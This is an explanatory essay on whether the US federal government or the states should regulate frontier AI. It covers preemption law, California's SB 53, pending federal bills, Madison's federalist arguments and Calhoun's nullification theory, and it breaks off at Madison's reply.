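# Should the federal government or the states regulate frontier AI?

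## Who can make rules for frontier AI in a federal system

The United States is a federation, so the national and state governments share the power to make law. Congress legislates for the whole country, and each of the fifty state legislatures legislates for its own territory. Both levels have taken up safety rules for the most capable AI systems, and since 2025 politicians at both levels have argued over whether federal law should preempt, or displace, what the states enact.

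Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies build. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training as a stand-in. California's 2025 frontier law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer, but the heavier duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The computation threshold is crude, and from 2027 a state department must advise each year on whether the definitions still fit.

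These laws address catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

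Rules for frontier models are a small part of state AI regulation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists them as one of six main kinds, alongside others such as rules on companion chatbots, deepfakes and surveillance pricing. Thirty-eight states adopted AI laws in 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Much of the "patchwork" that companies complain about therefore has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and objections to fifty sets of chatbot rules do not automatically apply to rules for frontier models.

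It matters which government regulates frontier AI developers, partly because there are very few of them. A House draft of June 2026 would have required audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A single large state where all four do business can regulate most of the industry on its own. The market is also national, because a developer normally trains one model and offers it everywhere. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* rests much of its case on this point, arguing that AI development affects interstate commerce far more than the technologies that states regulated in the past. The worst harms would also cross state lines, since someone in Ohio can misuse a model trained in California to attack a target in Texas.

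While Congress does nothing, one state's safety rule may protect people in the other forty-nine, who would otherwise have no rule. A badly designed state rule also burdens those people, and they can't vote in the state that wrote it.

### Federal and state powers

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, and the most important one here is the power to regulate commerce among the states. States need no such grant because they have a general power to govern, which judges call the police power and which covers public health, safety and welfare (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023, *Federal Preemption*). The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people all powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the United States nor prohibits to the states.

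Judges have sometimes read Congress's commerce power narrowly. Around 1870 the Supreme Court struck down, for most of the country, a federal product safety law against the sale of dangerous lamp oil. Justia's *Federal Police Power* explains the Court's reasoning that the power over commerce among the states effectively denied Congress any power over trade within each state. For about a century up to 1937, according to the annotated Constitution from the Government Printing Office (GPO, 2012), litigants often used the Tenth Amendment to cut back powers that the Constitution expressly gives Congress. The modern reading is far broader, and the present dispute is mainly about what happens to state law if Congress regulates companies that sell AI models nationwide, rather than whether it could.

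Until then, the federal government and the states hold concurrent power, meaning each may act without the other. Taxation is the usual example. Both can also set safety rules for AI developers, Congress under its commerce power and the states under their police power. Even when Congress has not acted, federal courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily.

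When federal and state rules conflict, the Supremacy Clause determines which prevails. Under the clause, as reprinted in Justia's *Supremacy Clause Versus the Tenth Amendment*, federal laws made "in Pursuance" of the Constitution are the supreme law of the land and bind the judges in every state. A federal statute that exceeds Congress's powers therefore does not displace state law, and neither does a federal policy preference that has not been enacted. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes two ordinary ways a state law can be displaced: Congress enacts a preempting statute, or a court finds that the state law conflicts with valid federal law. Both require an act of Congress.

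### When federal law displaces state law

In every preemption case the courts ask what Congress intended. Adkins and colleagues sort the answers into a few types.

Express preemption is the simplest kind of preemption, because Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline, and the Supreme Court applied that clause to state guidelines on fare advertising.

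Under field preemption, judges infer that Congress meant to leave the states no room to regulate, even though no preemption clause covers the case. They infer this when federal regulation is pervasive enough or the federal interest dominant enough. Even state laws that agree with federal law are then invalid, but states can still regulate outside the field. Nuclear safety is one such field, yet the Supreme Court let California halt new nuclear plants until there was adequate disposal for spent fuel, because it accepted that the state was worried about the plants' economics, not radiation.

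Conflict preemption applies to state laws that are incompatible with federal law. In the Court's hypothetical example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. No seller can obey both, so the state law is preempted. Judges have also found a conflict where people can obey both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. This second test is looser and more contested. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects it, though his is a minority view.

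For policy, it is often more useful to ask how much room a federal rule leaves the states. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. For example, federal law on electronic fund transfers allows state laws that give consumers greater protection. A federal ceiling is a rule that states may not exceed. Congress set a ceiling for slaughterhouses by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down extra California rules on that ground, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both sets.

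Sometimes it is unclear whether Congress has set a minimum or a ceiling until a court rules. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs claimed under state law that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraints, partly to hold down costs and partly to let the public get used to airbags. The Court held that the state claim would defeat that purpose, so a safety standard that looked like a minimum was also a ceiling. It ruled this way even though the federal act's savings clause, which lists the state law that the statute leaves alone, preserved common-law liability. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), regulators had let manufacturers choose between two kinds of rear seatbelt. The Court decided that this choice had not been an important federal aim and let the state claim proceed.

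Under the presumption against preemption, courts are supposed to favor the states in doubtful cases. But Adkins and colleagues list several decisions in which the Supreme Court ignored the presumption. Anyone drafting an AI statute would be unwise to leave courts to infer whether it preempts state law.

A moratorium, by contrast, is a federal ban on state rules for a period, with or without a federal rule in their place. The best-known example would have stopped state and local regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate struck it from a budget bill on July 1, 2025, by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, interprets that decision as a clear rejection. The House draft of June 2026 was milder. It paired a three-year preemption of state laws with new federal rules,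 according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so frontier developers would have exchanged one set of duties for another. There is also a precedent for removing state rules without adding many federal ones. Congress did much the same for airlines in 1978, when it wanted the market to set fares, but that example does not show whether a market can be trusted with catastrophic risk.

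### Block, refuse, add, shape

A state might block a federal AI rule, refuse to help carry it out, add a rule of its own, or shape the federal rule before it passes. Talk of states "resisting" federal AI policy conflates these four powers, which have very little in common in law.

US states have no legal power to block valid federal laws. The leading case is *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that states may not "retard, impede, burden, or in any manner control" such laws (quoted by National Geographic). A state can sue and argue that Congress has exceeded its powers, but a court decides, and the state must accept the law if it loses. Governors and state legislatures don't vote on federal bills either. Senators represent states, but they answer to the voters there and take no instructions from the state government.

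Since *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not compel states to enact or enforce a federal regulatory program. Lawyers call this the anti-commandeering rule, and Wiki Law School traces it to the Tenth Amendment. A state could therefore decline to inspect AI laboratories on Congress's behalf, but the federal rule would stay in force and federal officials would have to do the inspecting. Preemption does not violate the anti-commandeering rule because, in the Court's reasoning, it applies to companies rather than states. The clause in the airline act, for example, gives airlines a federal right to operate free of state fare rules.

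Most of the present dispute is over states' power to add their own rules to federal law. A state may do so wherever federal law leaves room, as California did with SB 53. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, so new federal law could narrow its reach. It also voids any city or county rule, adopted since the start of 2025, that deals specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The industry would like Congress to preempt state rules in a similar way.

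People on both sides of this question see a role for the federal government. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 1 debate in Washington. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, asked for one consistent standard across all fifty states and warned that differing rules weigh most on small businesses. That worry is fair for AI law in general but has less force for frontier rules, whose thresholds exclude small businesses. His example of a clash came from online safety, where some laws require age checks while restricting the data needed to make them. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also saw a use for a common standard, but he wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave any direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican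 legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He also plans to reintroduce his own bill on AI safety protocols. Those positions are consistent if state rules are meant to fill a gap, and Fiefia said that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted.

The states' power to shape federal law is political, and Congress is free to ignore it. In June 2026 Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). States also supply models for federal drafters. The threshold of 10^26 operations appears in California's law, Fiefia's failed Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing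 new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the states influenced that change, because her party had won both chambers of Congress two weeks earlier.

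### The position in December 2026

Several states now have frontier laws. California's has been in force since January 1, 2026, and Connecticut's protection for whistleblowers at large frontier developers since October 1, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Mondaq reported in April. No federal statute displaces these laws. The administration has so far tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate when the new Congress arrives in January, but they think the states may still move faster. Trahan is still rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed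 on to the changes. At the Washington debate, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Butler did not expect it to. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be.

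## The argument that dividing power protects liberty

States cannot veto a federal AI law, but many people want them to keep some power over AI companies because they think citizens are safer with two governments than with one. James Madison gave the best-known version of this argument in 1788 in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote under a shared pen name to urge New Yorkers to support the new Constitution. Madison and Hamilton both claimed to have written the most relevant essay, number 51, though evidence in the text points to Madison.

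### The double security

Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, starts from the problem that people must give a government enough power to control them and then find a way to make it control itself. He thought elections were the main way of doing so, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" as well. His argument for dividing power between two levels of government has four premises:

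1. People who hold public power will sometimes abuse it, and elections alone won't always stop them.
2. If the Constitution splits power between two governments, the officials of each have a personal motive to defend their share.
3. When one government abuses its power, the other can resist, and citizens can support whichever one is protecting them.
4. Neither government is so strong that it can ignore resistance from the other.

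If all four hold, people's rights are safer than they would be under a single government. Madison called this a "double security" because the two governments control each other and the separate branches within each government also control one another.

He spends most of the essay on those branches. He wanted officeholders' private interests to match the powers of their office, so that even a senator who cares only about his own importance would object when the president takes over the Senate's work. The same reasoning applies to governors and state legislators, who lose importance when Washington takes over a subject. They therefore have a motive to fight AI preemption whatever they think of the proposed federal rule, so their opposition is only weak evidence that the rule is bad.

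About a week earlier, in *The Federalist 46*, Madison had described how states would resist the federal government. He expected people to feel closer to their state governments, which looked after their everyday concerns and had more jobs to hand out. If a federal measure was unpopular in a state, residents might refuse to cooperate with federal officers, the governor would show his displeasure, and the legislature would invent obstacles. A large state could create "very serious impediments", and several neighboring states together could put up more resistance than the federal government would want to face. If the federal government threatened all the states, they would write to one another, agree on plans of resistance and, in the last resort, fight. Madison estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, against a militia of nearly half a million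 under officers whom the states had appointed.

The letter that 203 state lawmakers signed in June 2026 against the three-year freeze on state AI laws is a very mild example of the correspondence between states that Madison described. He was describing political resistance, which is different from nullification, the claim that a state may declare a federal law void within its borders. He also admitted that states could use the same methods against a federal measure that was entirely justified. State resistance could therefore protect people from a bad federal AI policy or obstruct a good one. Madison did not think states had a claim to power for its own sake. He saw the state and federal governments as agents of the people, who should be free to trust the federal government more if it governed better.

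The argument's weak premise is that neither government can simply override the other, and the Supreme Court has acknowledged this weakness. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), Missouri state judges challenged a rule that made them retire at seventy, arguing that a federal law against age discrimination forbade it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, sided with Missouri. She thought the check on abuses of power was perhaps the main benefit of federalism, and she quoted Madison's double security and Hamilton's claim that people whose rights one government invades can use the other for redress. But she called Hamilton's account perhaps optimistic and accepted that people could fairly dispute how well the system had worked. She wrote that the two powers restrain each other "only if both are credible", and that the Supremacy Clause gives the federal government "a decided advantage".

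*Gregory* gives the states little help in court against AI preemption. O'Connor held that courts should not read a federal statute as overriding a state's choice of its own officials unless Congress has made that intention clear. Choosing judges is part of how a state governs itself, whereas safety rules for AI companies are ordinary regulation, and she accepted that Congress may legislate even in areas that states have traditionally regulated. Four of the nine justices rejected even the requirement that Congress make its intention clear. Byron White, in a separate opinion joined by John Paul Stevens, thought the only question was whether judges counted as employees under the statute. The other two, Harry Blackmun and Thurgood Marshall, dissented.

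Twenty years later, in *Bond v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the argument from governments to individuals. Carol Anne Bond had put caustic chemicals on a former friend's mailbox, car door handle and doorknob, causing the woman a minor burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a statute that implements the international treaty on chemical weapons. She received six years in prison, nearly three times the longest term she said she could have expected under Pennsylvania law. The lower court had ruled that only a state could argue that Congress was intruding on state powers. All nine justices disagreed and let Bond make the argument herself, though they expressed no view on whether she was right.

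Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion in *Bond* describes two liberties. The first is freedom from federal laws that exceed Congress's powers. A frontier developer charged under a future federal AI statute could claim this freedom, as the defendant in *Bond* did. The second is political: people who want a say in shaping their own times can persuade their state to pass a law, without depending entirely on "a remote central power". Californians who campaigned for SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, exercised this liberty, and developers have to obey the resulting law. The same constitutional principle therefore supports both a company that wants fewer federal rules and residents who want more state rules. *Bond* gives no way to choose between them, because the Court had no reason to consider a case in which some people use their political liberty to regulate others.

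### Why Madison also wanted a large republic

Madison had made an argument in *The Federalist 10*, in November 1787, that seems to point the other way. He defined a faction as a group, either a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. He argued that removing the causes of faction would require destroying liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests, so a constitution has to control the effects. A minority faction can cause plenty of trouble, but a majority faction is more dangerous because it can't be outvoted.

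Madison's remedy for oppression by a majority was a larger republic. A small society contains few interests, so one of them is more likely to make up a majority, and its members can easily act together. "Extend the sphere", he wrote, and a majority is less likely to share a motive to oppress the rest, and will find it harder to organize if it does. He added that large electorates have more good candidates to choose from and are harder for bad ones to win over by trickery. Madison concluded that the Union would protect minorities better than its member states could. A craze for paper money or for canceling debts, for example, might take over one state without spreading to the whole country.

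Madison could hold both views because he was worried about two dangers. He thought that two levels of government would protect citizens from their rulers, and that a large and varied society would keep one group of citizens from oppressing another. Just after introducing the double security in *The Federalist 51*, he warns that splitting the Union into smaller confederacies or states would make oppression by majorities easier. He predicts that Rhode Island on its own would be so badly misgoverned that its factions would soon call for some outside power. At the Constitutional Convention he had tried and failed to give Congress a veto over state laws. In *The Federalist 46* he was answering opponents who feared that the new government would destroy the states, so he had good reason to stress how strong the states were.

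The argument from size supports federal regulation of frontier AI in one respect. Madison wanted the national legislature to handle "great and aggregate interests" and the states to handle local ones, and a risk of mass casualties across state lines clearly belongs in the first group. It is less clear that his fear of small republics applies to California. The state has roughly 39 million people, about ten times as many as the first census counted in the United States in 1790, and a wide variety of interests, including an AI industry with many lobbyists. A majority of Californians could still treat AI companies unfairly, but the state is far larger and more varied than Rhode Island was in 1788. A better objection to California's influence is that the variety of interests inside the state does not protect people elsewhere, who cannot vote there.

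### When the states are the oppressors

American history gives good reason to doubt that states protect liberty. Southern states maintained slavery until the Civil War, and for much of the century that followed they enforced segregation and kept Black citizens from voting, often while defending states' rights. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that the main effect of federalism on freedom in the United States had been to let white majorities in the South oppress a minority, and that an American who disapproves of racism should disapprove of federalism.

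Franz Neumann, a German political theorist who had fled the Nazis, argued more generally in "On the Theory of the Federal State", an essay from the 1950s, that federalism has no value of its own. He thought that whether divided power protects anyone depends on the social and political forces behind each government. If a state government answers only to the dominant group in its territory, giving it more independence gives that group more power over everyone else.

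Riker also doubted that people create federations for the sake of liberty. According to Feeley's summary of his account in *The Political Theory of Federalism*, small allied polities join together because they fear for their security and want to pool resources against a common enemy. They may discover other benefits afterwards, such as a common market. O'Connor had written that there was "no doubt about the design" of American federalism as a check on government, but on Riker's account, liberty may have been more a way to win support for the federation than the reason for creating it.

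Not all of the history of slavery counts against the states, however. Before the Civil War, several northern states passed laws to protect Black residents from slave catchers, while federal law helped slaveholders recover people who had escaped. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court struck down a conviction under one of these state laws because the law conflicted with federal rules. National power helped the oppressors in that case, but a century later Congress and the federal courts used it to force southern states to end legal segregation.

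In the civil rights era, federal law helped by setting a floor, and states remained free to protect people further. Riker's evidence from the South therefore supports a federal floor for AI safety, but it gives little support to a federal ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules. Supporters of a ceiling need a different argument, such as the burden of conflicting rules.

Seidman (2013) argues that federalism has helped justice at some times and harmed it at others, and that people disagree about what justice requires anyway. He thinks they should argue about that directly instead of "changing the subject to talk about federalism". This is a fair criticism of much of the debate over AI preemption. Someone who would support preemption under a president they like and oppose it under the next one is arguing about how strict the rules should be. Still, nobody knows who will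 be president when the most dangerous models arrive, so it makes sense to care about which institutions will be able to say no to that president.

### Is decentralization enough?

Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin, in *Federalism: Political Identity and Tragic Compromise* (2008), object that people who praise federalism are usually praising decentralization. A national government decentralizes when it lets local officials make some decisions because they know local conditions better, and it can take those decisions back. Under federalism, the member states have a right to decide, even when this frustrates national policy. France could let its regions try different rules without becoming a federation. Feeley and Rubin think that true federalism makes sense mainly as a compromise between groups who do not share a political identity and would otherwise refuse to live in one country. They think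 the United States no longer has such a division.

Congress could easily follow their advice on AI by writing one national safety standard and letting state attorneys general enforce it, or by inviting a few states to test different audit rules and report back. Local officials would be involved, and companies would face one standard.

The obvious reply is that a central government can withdraw powers it has lent, and is most likely to do so when local officials get in its way. If people could rely on Congress to share power whenever sharing was wise, they would not need a check on Congress. Feeley and Rubin's distinction is therefore a good answer to claims about local knowledge and experiments, which need only decentralization, but a weaker answer to Madison, whose argument depends on states having powers that the federal government cannot take away at will.

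It is hard to settle with evidence whether dividing power protects liberty. *Federalism as Compared to What?* argues that supporters make many claims for federalism but rarely test them by comparing federations with other countries. Even a quick comparison shows that federalism is neither necessary nor sufficient for liberty. New Zealand and Denmark are unitary states and among the freest countries in the world, while the Soviet Union had a federal constitution. Federalism could still make liberty more likely to survive in a country that is at risk of losing it.

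### Loyalty and competition

Jacob Levy, a political theorist at McGill University, defends federalism but accepts that most of the usual arguments for it don't describe any real country. Levy (2007), in *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties*, points out that provinces are generally too few, too large and too rigid to compete for residents as shops do for customers. Many are also tied to a particular ethnic or cultural group. Levy thinks this attachment, which economists may regard as a flaw, is what makes provinces useful. Central governments tend to accumulate power, and people are more likely to stand up to them if they are already loyal to another government with some power of its own. He finds versions of this idea in Montesquieu, *The Federalist* and Tocqueville.

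Levy's theory fits Quebec better than California. Madison expected Americans to feel closest to their states at first, though he allowed that this could change. Two centuries of migration, war and national media have greatly weakened that attachment. Party loyalty has partly replaced it as a reason for states to resist the federal government, since governors readily resist a president from the other party. On AI, though, some of the resistance has come from the president's own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, organized against the three-year freeze.

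Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in a 1995 article that competition between states can limit government. If one state taxes or regulates too heavily, workers and businesses leave for another, so politicians who want their tax revenue have a reason to hold back. Weingast called this system market-preserving federalism and set five conditions for it. Each level of government must have its own defined authority, and the states must have the main responsibility for regulating the economy. The national government must maintain a common market between the states, the states must pay for their own mistakes without bailouts, and no single government may be able to change the arrangement on its own.

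Both sides of the AI dispute can appeal to Weingast's conditions. Schruers and other industry representatives can say that conflicting state rules break up the common market. Defenders of the states can answer that preemption takes away the regulatory power that competition between states depends on. But this competition works poorly for frontier AI, because leaving a state does not free a developer from rules on what companies offer to that state's residents. A developer that moved its offices from California to Nevada would still want Californian customers, so it would still have to follow any such rules in California.

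Competition can also weaken rules that people need. A state that attracts an AI laboratory with lax safety requirements gets the jobs and tax revenue, while most of the people an accident could hurt live elsewhere. Weingast was explaining how markets survive predatory governments, not how to protect people from a dangerous product.

### Whose liberty does frontier AI threaten?

Madison assumed that each government would hold only a portion of the people's power. In AI safety, both governments can regulate the same conduct, so the second is an extra burden for a developer that mainly wants to be left alone. The developer has to satisfy California as well as the federal government, and California cannot permit a model that federal law forbids. Having two governments helps a developer chiefly when one restrains the other. Hamilton predicted that people would turn to one government for relief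 from the other, as AI companies do when they ask Congress to override state law, and as residents do when they turn to their state because Congress has done nothing.

Users want access to good models, and a strict rule in one large state could delay a release everywhere. They also want their conversations protected from misuse by the company or by officials who demand them. A second government could help users resist such demands, but it could just as well make its own. There is no general reason to expect two governments to ask for less personal data than one.

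The threat to residents who could be killed or injured by a frontier model comes from a private company or from whoever misuses its product. Madison's double security does little to address this threat because it is meant to restrain governments, and a government that does nothing while a company builds something dangerous is not exceeding its powers. Madison had written that a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed, and regulating AI companies is part of that task. *The Federalist 10* does discuss private groups, and a few AI developers that put their own interests ahead of public safety would be a minority faction in Madison's sense. But his only remedy for a minority faction was that the majority would outvote it. He did not foresee how well a small group with a lot of money at stake can lobby against a large public whose members each give the issue little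 attention.

Two governments can still help residents by giving them a backup regulator. If Congress is deadlocked or a federal agency is too close to the industry, a state can act. Each government needs only the power to check the company, not the other government. A federal ceiling removes this backup, which is probably the best liberty-based argument residents have against one. The backup's value depends on the two regulators failing for different reasons. If state and federal officials listen to the same lobbyists and lack the same technical expertise, they may well make the same mistake.

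Residents can't protect themselves by moving, either. *Federalism and Freedom*, an article in the *Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*, argues that the plausible link between federalism and liberty is that states can offer competing norms and an escape from oppressive laws. Even that escape requires national rules that guarantee a right to travel between states and limit each state's power to its own territory. Moving to a neighboring state can free someone from an abortion ban or drug laws, but it can't protect them from an engineered virus or an attack on the power grid. A family that moved from Nevada to California because of SB 53 would gain almost nothing, since the law changes what developers do, and a safer model is safer for people in Nevada too.

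Madison's concern applies most closely to citizens who face a federal government allied with a few AI companies. An administration might, for example, protect the companies from regulation in exchange for privileged access to the best models, then use those models to monitor its opponents. States with independent authority over the companies could require them to disclose what they are doing. States could also protect employees who report abuses, as Connecticut's whistleblower law already does for safety concerns at large frontier developers. Preemption could remove this authority at the request of the people it was supposed to restrain. But a state government could make a similar bargain with a company based there, and citizens would then need the federal government to step in.

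AI might also weaken the kind of resistance that Madison described. He argued in *The Federalist 46* that the federal government would need local residents to cooperate and that its soldiers would be far outnumbered in a fight. If AI systems eventually do much of the work of investigators, clerks and soldiers, a government will need fewer people to follow its orders, and residents who refuse to cooperate will hinder it less. This is speculative, but it suggests that states would have to rely more on legal power over AI companies and less on their residents' unwillingness to help.

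### Classical liberals on preemption

Classical liberals, who want to limit government whoever runs it, disagree about AI preemption. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants Congress to take the lead because AI is a national market. In 2024, its analyst Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period" with no new AI regulation. On this view, the states are now most likely to overregulate, and Congress protects people's freedom to build and use AI by stopping the states. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was not writing about AI when it interpreted *Bond*, but its interpretation fits this position. It described federalism as first and foremost a way to protect personal freedom, not just states' rights. If so, a state has no liberty of its own to lose when Congress preempts a law that restricts its residents.

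Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, has long defended limits on central power. In *Libertarianism and Federalism*, Somin (2014) notes that the United States adopted federalism partly to prevent abuses of power. Much of his work is about what he calls voting with your feet. People choosing where to live have a good reason to study the options because their choice will change which laws apply to them, whereas one ballot almost never decides an election. A single national rule takes that choice away. Somin made this argument years before anyone tried to preempt state AI laws. It suits laws on surveillance pricing, which people can avoid by moving to another state, much better than laws meant to prevent catastrophes that cross state lines, since people can't escape those by moving.

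The more cautious classical liberals don't assume that either level of government is naturally better for freedom. Levy (2006) argues in *Federalism and the Old and New Liberalisms* that a more federalist constitution is not automatically a freer one, because the liberal case for federalism depends on how power is actually balanced. *American Federalism*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center, likewise concludes that federalism can support liberty but does not necessarily do so. This makes a bill like the FRONTIER Act hard for a classical liberal to judge. Preempting the states would reduce the number of governments that can interfere with AI developers today. But if a later administration used the new federal authority to reward companies for political favors, there might be no state regulator with enough power left to object.

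## Concurrent majority: requiring each section's consent

In Madison's account, a state that disliked a federal measure could protest, obstruct and look for allies, but it had no legal right to stop the measure. John C. Calhoun (1782–1850), a South Carolina politician who served as vice president and then as a senator, wanted states to have that right. He argued that government should act only with the consent of every major interest or section of the country. He called this the concurrent majority, as opposed to the numerical majority, which counts only voters. Under this principle, a federal AI law would need the agreement of the states, or of whichever groups had a major stake in it.

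### Why Calhoun distrusted majorities

Calhoun set out the theory in *A Disquisition on Government*, finished in 1849 and reprinted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Union and Liberty*. He starts from the claim that people feel what happens to them more strongly than what happens to others, so anyone with power will tend to use it at other people's expense. Elections make officials answer to voters, but Calhoun thought this only shifted the danger from officials to the majority, because officials who faithfully serve the majority will help it exploit everyone else.

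Elections would be enough if every law affected everyone alike. Calhoun's main example of a law's unequal effects is taxation. A government collects money from the whole community and pays it to officials, contractors and suppliers. Even if the tax is equal, some people get back more than they paid and others less, so the community splits into "tax-payers and tax-consumers" who want opposite things.

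Madison hoped, in *The Federalist 10*, that a large country with many interests would rarely produce an oppressive majority. Calhoun expected small interests to make concessions to one another instead, until together they had a majority, and he thought a larger and more varied country made it harder to write laws that treat everyone equally. He also thought that little more than a quarter of the community might control the government, because a party needs only a majority of the voters and the dominant group within the party needs only a majority of its members.

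He did not think a written constitution could prevent this. The majority fills the offices that interpret the constitution and will read its own powers broadly, and the minority can't enforce a narrower reading. Separate branches of government don't help if the same majority controls them all. Calhoun concluded that each interest needs the power to stop the government from acting, which he called a negative.

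The veto is supposed to produce compromise. If every interest can block a law, none gains by proposing one that enriches it at others' expense. The interests have to find measures that benefit everyone, because otherwise government would stop and anarchy would follow. Calhoun admitted that representing every interest perfectly might be impossible. He thought consulting a few of the largest would achieve most of the benefit, since a coalition that big would leave too few people outside it to be worth plundering.

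Calhoun answered the objection that such a government would be too slow, especially in an emergency, by pointing to juries. Twelve jurors regularly reach unanimous verdicts in cases where experienced judges disagree, he argued, because they know they must agree. He also cited Poland, where any member of the Diet, the national legislature, could veto a bill and cancel everything else the session had passed. That system lasted more than two centuries. Among the Six Nations of what is now New York State, he wrote, each of 42 delegates had a veto, and the confederacy became the most powerful in the region.

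The jury is a poor comparison because jurors have no stake in the verdict, whereas deadlock often suits some legislators and the people who lobby them. If Congress can't agree on an AI safety rule, the government keeps running and AI companies carry on without the rule, which some of them may prefer. A group that likes the existing situation has no reason to compromise, however long the deadlock lasts. Poland is an even worse example. Calhoun conceded that powerful neighbors used the system to control the election of its kings. Foreign governments could also paralyze the Diet by bribing a single deputy.

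### Nullification and the crisis of 1832–33

Calhoun developed these ideas during a fight over tariffs. In 1828 Congress placed high duties on imports to protect manufacturers, mostly in the North. South Carolina's planters sold cotton abroad and bought manufactured goods, so the tariff raised what they paid without raising what they earned. Calhoun was vice president and could not openly oppose the administration, so he anonymously drafted the *South Carolina Exposition and Protest* (1828) for the state legislature.

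The *Exposition* calls southerners "the serfs of the system". Calhoun calculated that without a 45% duty they could make as much profit selling cotton at 5.5 cents a pound as they then made at 10 cents. He exaggerated, because the duty is a percentage of the price before tax, so removing it lowers a price by at most 31%, and his figure also assumes that a plantation spends all its money on taxed goods. But he was right that a law written in general terms was moving money from exporters to manufacturers.

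Calhoun argued that Congress had misused its power to tax imports for revenue, and that courts could not correct this because judges do not look into legislators' motives. He concluded that each state had the right to judge whether Congress had exceeded its powers. He reasoned that if the federal government alone decided the limits of its own power, the Constitution had not really divided power.

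Calhoun defended this view publicly in July 1831. In *John C. Calhoun's Fort Hill Address, 1831*, he described the Constitution as a compact, or agreement, to which each state was a party, and said each state could judge violations of it. He did not mind whether people called this power "state-right, veto, nullification", or something else.

Under nullification, a state could declare a federal law unconstitutional and suspend it within its borders unless three-fourths of the states, the proportion needed to amend the Constitution, overruled the objection. This power is narrower in theory than the concurrent majority of the *Disquisition*, because a state may object only to laws that exceed Congress's powers, not to every law that hurts it. But the limit is weak, since each state decides for itself what those powers are. In the *Fort Hill Address*, Calhoun admitted that a state might abuse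 so great a power, but he thought the states that had created the Union could be trusted to preserve it.

Congress passed another high tariff in 1832. That November a South Carolina convention declared both tariffs void in the state from the following February. President Andrew Jackson regarded this as a threat to the Union, according to *Andrew Jackson on Nullification December 1832*. He issued a proclamation against it on December 10 and asked Congress for a Force Bill authorizing him to use federal troops. No other state joined South Carolina. In March 1833 Congress passed the Force Bill along with a compromise tariff that would lower duties over about nine years. South Carolina then withdrew its ordinance against the tariffs but nullified the Force Bill.

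South Carolina had gained much lower tariffs, so Calhoun's supporters could say that his method worked. But the compromise came from an ordinary majority in Congress, which had also voted to let the president use troops and had never accepted that a state could veto its laws. Both governments compromised mainly because they feared a war. Relying on that fear is a dangerous way to reach compromises, and it failed in 1861.

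### Madison's reply

Supporters of nullification claimed to be following resolutions that Madison had drafted for Virginia in 1798 to protest federal laws on foreigners and on criticism of the government. Madison, then 79, strongly disagreed and explained why in an August 1830 letter to a Massachusetts congressman, *To Edward Everett*.

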